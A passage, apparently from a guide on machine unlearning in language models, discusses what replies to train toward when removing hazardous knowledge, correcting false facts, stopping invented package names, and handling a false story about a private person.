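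A refusal is the best counter-example here, and it should give the real reason. If some of the knowledge has survived, "I don't know" may be false, but "I can't help with that" is still true. Training on refusals removes little of the knowledge by itself, so the developer should combine it with a method that acts on the knowledge directly. The training data should also include harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as how vaccines work, with ordinary answers.

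Hiding the unlearning matters less here than when the forgotten information concerns a private person, because a refusal on this subject exposes no individual and developers often announce such restrictions. Secrecy still has some value because, as Chen and colleagues warn, someone who identifies a model as unlearned may try to recover the forgotten information. That risk is a reason to make the removal robust, but a poor reason to disguise the refusal as an answer.

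### A wrong fact

When a model has learned something false, the developer often knows the right answer. The best counter-example is then a generated reply that states the correct fact and has been checked against a reliable source. Matching a model retrained without the false statement would be a weaker goal, because the retrained model might know the right answer from other data but might also make a new mistake.

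*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which tries to stop models from recommending software packages that don't exist, describes a problem in earlier work by Tan and colleagues. Aggressive unlearning damages the model's other abilities, while cautious unlearning leaves it fluent enough to make up new false answers in place of what it unlearned. Tan and colleagues therefore taught the model to fall back on a response such as "I'm not sure."

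Admitting uncertainty suits questions with no known answer. For example, if no package does what the user wants, no correct name can replace the invented one. When a correct answer exists, admitting uncertainty is safer than making another error, but the user still doesn't get the information. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing, in which a refusal or an empty response replaces the fact. A developer can use the same kind of edit to replace a wrong fact with the right one.

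The Norwegian complaint concerns a false murder story about a private person. Training the model on a full and accurate biography would correct the story, but it would also put more of the man's personal data into the model. The better counter-example is a response stating that the model has no reliable information about him.
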